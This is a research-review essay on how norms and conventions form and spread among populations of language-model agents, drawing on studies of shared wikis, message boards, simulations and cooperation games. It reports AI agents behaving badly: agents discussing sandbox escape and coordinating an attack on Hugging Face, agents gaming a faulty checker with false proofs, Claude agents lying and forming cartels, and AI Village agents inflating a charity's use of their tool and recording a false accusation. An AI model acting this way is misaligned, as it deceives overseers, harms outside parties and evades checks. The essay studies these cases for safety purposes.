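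Conventions that need no enforcement are generally easier for newcomers to learn. An agent that uses the wrong word in the naming game loses points straight away, so it can learn from its own mistakes. A norm such as reporting a colleague that fakes a test result is harder to learn. If no agent has faked a result since the newcomer arrived, the newcomer may have learned the group's daily routine perfectly without learning that it should report a faked result. Explicit instructions could fill this gap, but only for the breaches that somebody anticipated.

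## How patterns pass to agents that come later

Later agents can adopt a pattern from records that earlier agents left behind, such as a written rule, even if they have never seen it applied. The earlier and later agents need never run at the same time, which matters because whole groups of AI agents often end at once.

### Coordination through traces

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build. A termite that finds a pellet of mud tends to add its own. The growing pile attracts more termites, which add more pellets, and together they build a pillar that none of them planned.

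Text can do the same for language-model agents. On the public wiki where agents swapped test answers, an agent that found "R4" on a page usually wrote "R4" too, which left one more example for the next agent. A trace like this passes on a pattern only if it lasts until a later agent finds it and affects what that agent does.

A record that keeps everything also slows change. The wiki agents' own leanings would soon erode an early lead for one name if each generation copied only the one before. Suppose instead that a page keeps every use and each newcomer copies from the whole page. Once there are *n* uses on it, one more changes the shares by only about 1/*n*. Under the copying rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to the wiki, the expected gap between a form's present share and its long-run share then shrinks in proportion to

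*n*^(−*s*)

where *s* is the sum of the two floors, the probabilities of writing each form when only the other is in view. For typographic habits, *s* was 0.28, so the gap halves when the page has grown about twelvefold. For coined names, *s* was 0.09, and the page would have to grow about 2,200-fold. If it started with ten uses, that means 22,000. The first few agents' choice of name would be practically permanent, even though every newcomer leans slightly away from it. If newcomers read only the latest entries, the old ones stop counting and the drift speeds up again.

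### Four channels

A pattern can reach a later agent by at least four routes.

| Channel | Where the pattern is kept | Must the agents overlap in time? | When a newcomer meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | In what the current agents do | Yes | While it works with them |
| Written artefacts | In shared files, pages or messages | No | When it looks, or something directs it there |
| Inherited memory | In a memory file | No | At the start of its session |
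| Training on earlier agents' output | In the model | No | Before it has any context |

In the corridor and the naming game, agents pick up patterns by observing how other agents behave. This also happens in the AI Village, where Kozobarich noticed that once one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do too. A habit that exists only in behaviour disappears if all the agents stop at the same time.

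Written artefacts persist, but they pass on a pattern only if later agents read them. Agents do read AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents that is kept with a project's other files and covers topics such as coding conventions and tests. According to OpenAI, which released the format in August 2025, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks have adopted it. When people write the file, it passes on their instructions rather than patterns that agents developed themselves. But an agent could also use it to pass on such a pattern, for example by adding a line about how other agents on the project name their tests.

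An agent that inherits a memory does not have to search for it. Patterns can also enter a model through training. A developer may train a new model on transcripts of earlier agents, or on web data that includes pages agents wrote. The wiki messages could end up in a training set this way, since the researchers who investigated them published a copy, as noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* notes.

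An agent that learned a pattern in training would follow it even in an empty environment, so deleting the pages left by earlier agents would make no difference. If each model learned from the previous model's output, this would be a form of iterated learning in which the developers' choice of training data also filtered the patterns.

Researchers can find out how a pattern passes to newcomers by blocking one channel at a time. If a newcomer without a memory file or access to shared files still picks up the pattern, it must have learned it from the other agents' behaviour or in training. If it also follows the pattern when it is alone, training is enough to explain it.

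### A world with unreadable notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, stopped agents in a simulated world from passing on information in writing. Unlike the ten residents of Emergence World, these agents had successors.

Each run began with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells where food was scarce. An agent lived for at most 100 steps. It could use energy to produce offspring, which inherited a slightly altered copy of its personality traits. Its only memory between steps was a short note to itself. It could also create artefacts, named texts of up to 500 tokens that stayed on the grid for others to read, edit, carry away or destroy. A run could last 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans, so knowledge of the distant past had to come from artefacts or from a chain of conversations.

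In the main condition, agents could read the artefacts they came across. In another, they could create artefacts but could not perceive any afterwards. The researchers ran each condition five times.

| | Readable artefacts | Unreadable artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of the population | 1,671 steps | 2,251 steps |
| Artefacts created per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Average complexity score of the texts | 0.68 | 0.60 |
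| Share of artefacts rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |

Populations that couldn't read artefacts lasted about a third longer than those that could. The researchers suggest this was probably because the agents had less to take in. Consistent with this explanation, populations whose agents saw the previous 20 steps instead of only the current one lasted just 755 steps on average. However, five runs are few, and all the agents ran on a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters. A stronger model might cope better with the extra text.

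The populations without readable artefacts were less organised. Their groups scored lowest of the eight conditions on collective memory and division of labour, and their agents helped one another less. These populations also split into more communities, 16.6 on average. An AI model produced the scores by tagging the agents' logs.

Some of these differences follow almost automatically from the set-up. When agents couldn't see earlier artefacts, for example, they had little chance to build on them, and the study found only short chains of artefacts that built on one another. The drop in division of labour is more informative, because agents could still talk to each other and might have shared out the work that way.

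By contrast, the tagging model found more norms per community when artefacts were unreadable than in any other condition, so agents evidently didn't need written records to form norms. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms were short-lived, but it infers this from their number and the lack of records. Counting how many agent lifespans each norm survived would be a better test.

One dispute in the study outlived the agents that began it. At step 2,603 of a run, an artefact contained an order for everyone to report to a particular cell and a threat against those who refused. Another at step 2,707 described such mandates as outdated, and a third at step 2,790 repeated the threat. No agent lived for more than 100 steps, so the agent that gave the first order was dead before the last two artefacts appeared. Later agents probably picked up the dispute from the texts, although agents whose lives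 overlapped could also have passed it on in conversation.

A record can also pass on a lie. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, reasoning that this would keep others out of its way. Such a warning may remain after its author dies, when nobody can question the author about it.

Making more artefacts did not help when there were few successors to use them. When the prompt encouraged creativity, agents made 9.6 artefacts each, nearly twice as many as in the main condition. But they neglected food and offspring, and their populations lasted only 108 steps on average, hardly longer than one lifespan.

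### Unread guides and well-read errors

The agents in the AI Village also write a great deal for later agents. Kozobarich describes the agents writing essays, handoff notes, lists of lessons learned and even poems, which they store using their Google and GitHub accounts. They write onboarding guides but don't point new agents to them, and later agents then rediscover lessons already in the documents. The agents can now search the Village's history, but it has not become part of how they work.

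An agent's memory file is in its prompt from the start of every session, so the agent reads everything in the file, whether or not it is true.

During a project on global poverty, the agents built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents took this as a sign that the tool was useful and recorded it in memory to mention in all future outreach. By the end of the project, they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

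In another case, the agents voted one agent out of a game after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents let the vote stand, and one of them wrote a note saying the removed agent had falsely claimed platform problems. A later session that reads this note starts with the accusation but not the correction.

Useful guides went unread while a false claim spread, and the channel through which each reached agents seems to be a large part of the reason. Kozobarich describes informative cases but gives no counts, and nobody deliberately varied the channel. An experiment could easily do this by putting the onboarding guide in the opening prompt of half the new agents and leaving the other half to find it.

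Kozobarich compares the neglected guides with *TerraLingua*, where artefacts mattered only when other agents reused them. The comparison holds for shared knowledge but not for survival, since the populations that could reuse artefacts died out sooner.

### An accidental blackboard

Records can also help agents that are working at the same time. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how the software consultancy Thoughtworks put ten engineers in a room in Barcelona to see how much they could build with coding agents. In four days they built a system for an airline's control centre, which rearranges aircraft, crews and passengers when something goes wrong.

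All the agents worked in one repository, the shared store of a project's files, and followed the same numbered specification. The engineers had told them to write plans linked to the specification's sections. With so many agents at work, the software often failed to build. To catch failures sooner, the engineers told the agents to continually save their changes to the repository and merge in the other agents' changes.

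The plans were also in the repository, so each agent now received the others' plans, with progress marked, along with the code. One agent was writing a component to check whether a proposed rearrangement broke any constraints. Another was writing the search for good rearrangements, which depended on that component. When one agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone until it was finished, then went ahead with notes on how the first had done the work.

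The engineers hadn't told the agents to coordinate like this. Once they noticed it, they began to exploit it, so the coordination was partly designed from then on. For instance, they told one agent to watch the repository and start integrating a colleague's cost model as soon as it arrived.

Computer scientists call this arrangement a blackboard system. Independent programs read from and write to a shared memory, each contributing the part of the solution it can. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a system described in 1980. Edwards-Alexander had used the idea in a university thesis, but in this case nobody had set up a blackboard system on purpose.

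This didn't last, because the constant updates overloaded the system that tests each change, and the engineers switched to sharing work in larger, more complete pieces. The agents then stopped getting regular news of one another's progress. A note that a task is in progress is useless to an agent that has already done the same task. Edwards-Alexander now recommends sending such notes through a channel outside the system that stores the code.

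This is one team's account of one week, and it gives no figures for duplicated work before and after the change. The engineers identified the prompt that triggered the behaviour, but Edwards-Alexander doubts they could reliably reproduce it. Still, in this example traces supported a division of labour, in which agents do well by doing different things, like the campers who each searched for firewood in a different direction.

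### Two million agents and little agreement

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical forums. By February 2026 it had more than two million registered agents. This makes it a useful test of whether large numbers and frequent contact are enough to produce shared patterns.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such patterns in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged these lists for each day. After the first few days the daily average hardly changed, although individual posts remained very different from one another.

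A stable average is weak evidence of order, because it would appear even if no agent ever read another's post. Suppose that two posts picked at random have an average similarity of *s*, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning, and that *N* independent posts appear each day. The similarity between two daily averages is then about

*s*/[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*]

If *s* is 0.1, this is 0.69 with 20 posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. Moltbook grew from 19 interacting agents on 28 January to more than 23,000 a week later, and that growth alone would have made its average seem to stabilise.

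The tests on individual agents are more convincing. Li and colleagues took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the first half of its posts with the second. The agents changed little, and the most active ones changed least. They did not change in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

Votes made no visible difference either. Li and colleagues compared successive windows of an agent's posts, for example ten at a time, and found that the next window was no closer in meaning to the posts that had scored well than to those that had scored badly. The results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. They also found that the posts an agent wrote after commenting on somebody else's post were, on average, no closer to that post than the ones it wrote before. Analysing wording instead of meaning gave the same results.

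No lasting leaders emerged either. A few agents attracted unusual attention each day, but they changed from day to day. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or the most notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those had comments naming a user or post, and only one had valid references, which did not agree with each other. Across the whole site, 81 per cent of posts received comments, so the agents mostly ignored these questions, and one usable set of answers is little evidence about consensus.

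Li and colleagues presented the work at the CAIS 2026 conference in May. They blame the agents' failure to reach consensus on the absence of shared social memory. According to the one-line summary in the conference programme, consensus did form, but this contradicts the paper's abstract.

That explanation is plausible but needs refining, because Moltbook keeps its posts and its agents have memories of their own. The agents may instead lack a common view, since each sees a small selection from hundreds of thousands of posts. On the German wiki, agents on the same page saw much the same text. Moltbook agents also gain nothing obvious by matching their neighbours, unlike agents in the naming game. The study did not add a shared memory and compare the results, so it cannot show which of these differences matters.

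The data also cover only about 12 days, from the site's launch to 8 February. A community of this size might need longer to develop leaders or a shared history.

Some regular patterns are still visible. The ten busiest commenters, out of more than 18,000, wrote about 42 per cent of all comments. Li and colleagues also saw agents take up a scheme for minting joke cryptocurrencies in thousands of posts, which they describe as rapid coordination driven by incentives. They cite a study by Manik and Wang of risky instructions and norm enforcement on the site, so agents there may respond to one another in ways that an average of later posts would miss. Before their analysis, Li and colleagues removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. This was sensible if the posts were spam, but it may also have removed cases of extreme copying.

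Researchers also cannot tell from posts alone what agents picked up from one another and what people told them to write. Li and colleagues treat Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but somebody has to set up each agent and write its instructions, and may also tell it what to post. Li and colleagues also suggest that an agent's course depends on its underlying model or initial prompt. If an owner has told an agent to write about gardening, it will keep to gardening however many votes it gets for something else. Human direction can also make agents falsely appear to converge, since a thousand posts about the same token might come from a thousand owners with the same idea.

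### Copies with the same aim

OpenAI's agents used at least two large message boards in 2026. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that agents using 3,700 different names posted 18,000 messages on the German wiki in six weeks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined a separate board in July, more than 50 of them within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 agents active there around 11 July, over 90 per cent quickly joined its main project at the time, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated with shared words, including HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. By 13 July, at least 19 had published keys for signing their messages, and a later wave of agents adopted the practice from the earlier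 one.

Joining so quickly looks like conformity, but similar agents might have done the same thing separately. About 95 per cent of those on the July board ran on one model, and nearly all had tasks from the same set. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 expected it to produce information relevant to their own tasks. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. (The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.)

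noze, an IT company's blog, applies this reasoning to the wiki. It compares the site to a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for the place where two strangers would each look for the other if they had to meet without communicating. Models that learned from the same text, it argues, make the same move when they face the same problem. The agents' names could have a similar explanation. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports, and copies of one model might well choose such names without seeing any others.

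Shared training does not explain everything, though. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are small and many are unconfirmed, but they suggest that the agents did not all go straight to one obvious place. Traces left by other agents may have helped draw so many to the German wiki.

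Agents on the July board both independently invented and copied one convention, the personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave an agent messages. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea because the board's main listing had become too long. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox, and its reasoning shows it knew this was not the existing practice. Later that day another agent created a similar directory. Within about seven minutes, yet another had inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made one for itself.

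Copies of a model can reach the same solution separately or learn it from one another. The wording helps to show which happened. The mailbox that failed had MAILBOX in its name, while the one that caught on had INBOX. Either word would have worked, so if later agents overwhelmingly wrote INBOX, that would be better evidence of a convention than the 19,504 messages that Wijk and colleagues linked to mailboxes.

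However, even a habit that looks arbitrary can come from the model rather than from other agents. The agents on the July board consistently began their messages with "zz". An agent on the German wiki had also given a page a name beginning with "ZZZ", to put it last in an alphabetical list. The wiki's investigators believe its agents were a different group, so the two groups may have arrived at similar prefixes because their models share a tendency to use them.

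HOLD and VETO provide stronger evidence, because some agents let other agents' messages decide what they did. One agent kept to a HOLD after noticing that many others were ignoring it. Another wanted to email a stranger and asked the board for consent or a veto. A colleague vetoed it, and the email was never sent. Copies acting separately could not have produced these results. But the conventions were far from reliable. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none, and went ahead.

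It is harder to tell whether the later wave of agents learned message-signing from earlier ones. Digital signatures are a standard technique that a capable model could suggest without having seen anyone use it. The later wave also arrived after the period the investigators examined, so they did not follow how it learned the practice. In the first wave, at least one agent adopted the form of the convention but acted on a signed message without checking the signature, the step that made signing useful.

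Researchers could settle this by restarting copies of the agents from the moment they first opened the board, with every HOLD changed to PAUSE and every INBOX to TRAY. Copies that wrote PAUSE and TRAY would be adopting what they found, while copies that still wrote HOLD would be drawing on their training. OpenAI says the main model is not available for such a replay, even to its own researchers, but about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

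## Whether the patterns that last are good ones

A pattern can last and spread even if people wouldn't want it. Some of the conventions on the July message board spread to later arrivals while the agents there were attacking a company.

A pattern may be stable, easy to learn, beneficial to the agents that follow it, or acceptable to people, but having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many AI assistants share an online service with limited capacity. Each can use it heavily for its own user or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. Heavy use could be stable and easy to learn without being beneficial to the assistants or acceptable to people.

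A stable pattern can leave every agent worse off, and the public goods game is one of the games used to study this. Each agent in a group of four has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The contributions are doubled and shared equally among all four, so each agent ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But an agent gets back only half of the unit it contributes, so it always earns more in that round by keeping it. "Never contribute" is therefore stable once everyone does it, and a newcomer could learn it from a few examples. If the contributions would have maintained something people need, the pattern leaves people worse off too.

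Agents can also benefit from a pattern at people's expense. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one seller undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. The higher prices benefited the sellers and harmed their customers. Anagnou and Salge also cite Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences.

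A harmful pattern can even spread among agents that don't know what they gain from it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions.

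| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Agents whose instructions led to short answers stayed in business longer, and short answers were usually wrong. None of the agents chose to give worse answers to make more money, because nobody told them how the market paid them and they had no memory or feedback. The second market had not settled by the end, since an agent that earns 100 units and writes 160 tokens is still losing money.

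### The case for organic alignment

Some people expect good patterns to win in the long run. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the AI company Softmax, calls his version of this idea "organic alignment". Softmax's *scaling alignment* says this alignment occurs when individuals that depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's healthy development. Its model is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism well.

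Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. An organically aligned agent is supposed to get better at aligning itself as it gets smarter. Shear has described this as a shared basin of attraction that greater intelligence makes more robust. He accepts that every agent has to keep aligning itself and could go wrong at any step. He compares the failure of organic alignment to a cancer and that of hierarchical alignment to a coup.

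A related argument relies on self-interest. Nearly every agent risks being dominated by a stronger agent or a coalition, so nearly every agent has a reason to support an arrangement that prevents this. Once enough agents support it, even the strong ones do better by joining. Agents with very different goals would then tend to settle on cooperation.

These arguments depend on several premises. The agents must continue to need one another, and an agent strong enough to win alone doesn't need the others. They must also value the group's welfare for its own sake, because an agent that cooperates only when it benefits will look the same until cooperation stops benefiting it. Finally, the group must be able to contain defectors. Shear says that a body needs an immune system as well as cooperative cells, but if attack is much easier than defence, a few defectors could do great damage before the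 others respond.

Finally, people have to belong to the group. A comment on *alignment first intelligence later*, a LessWrong post about Softmax's approach, warns that organically aligned AIs might start to see humans as parasites. Competition could push people out even if the agents aren't hostile, because agents that use fewer resources to look after people have more left for competing. Softmax plans to start with small groups of simulated agents and work up to alignment with humans, so it would test this premise last.

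The comparison with biology is also weaker than it looks. Evolution cannot design an organism from the top down, so its reliance on cooperation among parts does not show that cooperation works better than design. Softmax is right that an obedient AI is only as good as its instructions, but this does not show that the alternative is safe. *scaling alignment* sets out a research programme and reports no results.

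### Experiments on cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation grows among agents that could gain in the short run by being selfish. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. The agents alternate between giving and receiving.

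No two agents meet twice, so a recipient cannot repay its donor. But the donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent can therefore gain from a reputation for generosity. The agents all finish with 10 units if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

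In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the six agents that finish the game richest survive into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. They ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models. Cooperation rose on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving away 40 per cent of its units, and one in the tenth planned to give 62 per cent. With GPT-4o, one agent in the first generation planned to give 20 per cent, and one in the tenth planned to give 6 per cent.

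These are old models, and even Claude succeeded in only three runs out of five. Average donations in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs and 44 and 47 per cent in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold will end up selfish. Five runs are only weak evidence for this, because even if starting generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would be the three that started most generously one time in ten.

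The trend may also have come from how each model rewrites a strategy. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore rise or fall even if generosity had no effect on survival. The market experiment included a condition without payments to check for this drift, but the donor game had no equivalent.

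No one seems to have published a repeat of the donor game with newer models. The closest study is Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, which uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead. Four models from 2025 and 2026 wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the game. In each round, the two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The three types of strategy then competed in populations of 12, where the more successful types were more likely to multiply, until only one type was left.

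The table gives the share of populations that ended up entirely aggressive, averaged over the four models and three styles of prompt.

| Aggressive agents at the start | If success made no difference | No errors | One action in ten reversed by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Aggression did worse than chance without errors, even when most agents started out aggressive, and about as well as chance with errors. GPT-4o had been the least cooperative model in the donor game, but its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative here.

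Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could choose among three recent models and tell their assistants to be selfish or to serve the group. Users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. When the assistants played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone's welfare was low. This may be because an agent that contributes one unit in the public goods game gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The agent also sees only how many others contributed, so it cannot reward or punish any of them individually.

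These two studies suggest that populations can settle into cooperation when agents meet in pairs and can respond to what their partner did, but not in large anonymous groups. Both used fixed programs that the models had written in advance, so agents that can talk to one another might do better. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also examines whether agents cooperate in response to incentives and partners or by default. If that default came from training, it could disappear with the next model, even if the population had seemed stable.

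### Groups trapped against their own leanings

If greater intelligence makes good patterns more stable, it may do the same for bad ones. The May 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of opinions to examine how groups get stuck with an opinion their members would not otherwise favour. As in the experiment with two letters, the agents saw one another's opinions but remembered nothing.

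One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B consistently moved towards self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70 per cent started with biological sex classification, some groups moved to self-identification and others to biological sex classification. When 90 per cent started with biological sex classification, virtually all stayed with it. But when the pair was "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy, and groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

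The difference depends on the majority force β and the bias *h*, which pull against each other when most agents support the option that the model disfavours. The collective opinion settles where

*m*\* = tanh[β(*m*\* + *h*)]

If β is above 1 and *h* is small, this equation has a stable solution on each side. The one on the disfavoured side is the trapped state. As *h* grows, that solution moves towards the unstable one between the two sides, until they meet and both disappear. This happens when the size of the bias reaches

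*h*\_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. So the more strongly agents conform, the stronger the leaning that a majority can override.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, the researchers tested 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 per cent support for the disfavoured option. The formula correctly identified the pairs where groups stayed trapped and those where they recovered.

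### How a temporary push becomes permanent

A committed minority can push a group into a trapped state, and the group can stay there after the minority leaves. Suppose that 50 ordinary agents have a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards option A. These values are invented, but the table follows from the study's equations. If *z* is the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, the ordinary agents respond to

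*m*\_tot = (*m* + *zs*)/(1 + *z*)

where *s* is 1 if the committed agents support A and −1 if they support B.

| Step | Committed agents present | Ordinary agents supporting A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 99% |
| 2 | 10 for B | 93% |
| 3 | 15 for B | 3% |
| 4 | None | 3% |
| 5 | 5 for A | 12% |
| 6 | 6 for A | 99% |

The first and fourth steps have the same agents under the same conditions, yet nearly all support A in the first and B in the fourth, an effect called hysteresis. The agents don't remember the committed minority, but they still see the majority it created. Tipping the group to B takes just over 14 committed agents, while tipping it back takes between five and six, because the agents lean towards A. In a real group of 50, chance could tip the group somewhat earlier.

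De Marzo and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that supported gender self-identification. The group switched and did not switch back when the 35 left. On energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. When they gradually raised and lowered the number of committed agents, the group switched at different points in each direction, close to where the equations predicted. In some cases, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough to switch the group.

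In the study, calling these trapped states "misaligned" means that they go against the group's own leaning, not that they are harmful. Some of the pairs were matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, and people disagree deeply about many of the others. If a model's leaning were wrong, a group that went against it would be an improvement. To measure harm, researchers would need questions whose right answers people broadly agree on. The agents also had only one another's opinions to guide them, and evidence or arguments might free a trapped group.

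Larger models tended to have a higher majority force than smaller ones from the same family. This is a problem for the idea that greater intelligence keeps agents in a good basin, since it could also keep them in a bad one. Shear could fairly reply that these agents had no shared goal to guide them, but the argument would then depend mostly on a shared goal, which nobody has yet shown how to establish.

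### Honest agents that took up cheating

Agents can stop behaving well for reasons other than conformity. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, summarises Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library where everyone could see the accepted solutions.

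In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. Over the next 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it spread through the library and messages, and the checker accepted false solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw without hesitation | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
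| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never knew about it | 62% |

The agents that changed their minds had seen false solutions enter the library, so they thought the warning was a bluff. The rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage. A problem left the pool once the checker accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to a false solution that took far less effort.

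The agents who objected filed bug reports, warned the other agents and proposed fixes. One stopped working until somebody restored the integrity of the contest. But nobody was monitoring the reports, and the agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it or penalise whoever had submitted it.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected to cheating and 14 cheated, so the cheating did not spread by a minority giving in to a majority. Only five agents changed from reluctance to cheating. The cheats won because each could claim many problems quickly and the objectors could not stop them. Cheating was easy to copy and well rewarded, but we don't know whether it was stable, because the experiment ended when no problems were left to claim.

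### Ways to steer a population

Changing the incentives has the clearest experimental support. In the market experiment, the same model and initial instructions led to 94 per cent accuracy under one payment rule and 10 per cent under the other. Anagnou and Salge give the human example of trading firms racing to react a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. Firms spend heavily on speed, but the opportunities they compete for do not go away. Economists argue that the race would end if exchanges processed orders in frequent batches instead of continuously. For the mathematics agents, a comparable change would be to keep a problem open until someone had verified its solution.

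Agents may also behave better if they can find out how others have behaved. Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one round back instead of three. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses when public gossip can sustain giving among self-interested agents that never meet twice. Letting agents punish each other is riskier. In the donor game, it seemed to help the Claude agents, who hardly ever punished, but Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. DeepMind's researchers recommend graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes, but Clark's summary describes no test of either.

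Developers could seed a good convention by choosing how a population starts. The trapped states show that a large enough initial majority can decide the outcome. The donor game suggests something similar, but nobody deliberately set the first generation's generosity, so that experiment did not test seeding. Developers could also protect a convention with a permanent committed minority. In the worked example, six agents that always supported A would be enough to remove the trapped state. But an attacker could use the same method, and somebody has to decide which convention deserves protection.

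Mixing models would help if their biases cancelled out, but De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across the 100 topics, especially models from the same family. Selfish strategies also took over among the 512 simulated users, even though the users could choose from three developers' models. Variety may be more useful for monitoring. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends watching a group with a model from a different family, because whatever misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the others.

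Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also argues for testing groups as well as individuals, because a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any group tests in the reports that developers publish with new models. One exception is a simulated business contest in which Claude agents lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to make Claude harder for hostile agents to exploit, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out the training responsible.

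Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want agents representing different firms to cooperate in fixing prices. A test of a group of agents therefore has to measure the effects on outsiders as well as how well the agents do together.

Some tests of group behaviour need few resources. Willis and colleagues propose running a model's selfish and public-spirited strategies together in every proportion, in groups of up to 256, to see how quickly welfare falls as selfishness increases. De Marzo and colleagues make a first estimate without running a group. They show one agent made-up lists of opinions, measure β and *h*, and calculate whether a group could get trapped. But when they tried five wordings of the prompt, β and *h* shifted enough that a group might be at risk with one wording and safe with another. A developer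 would therefore have to repeat the test with the prompt that the agents will receive.
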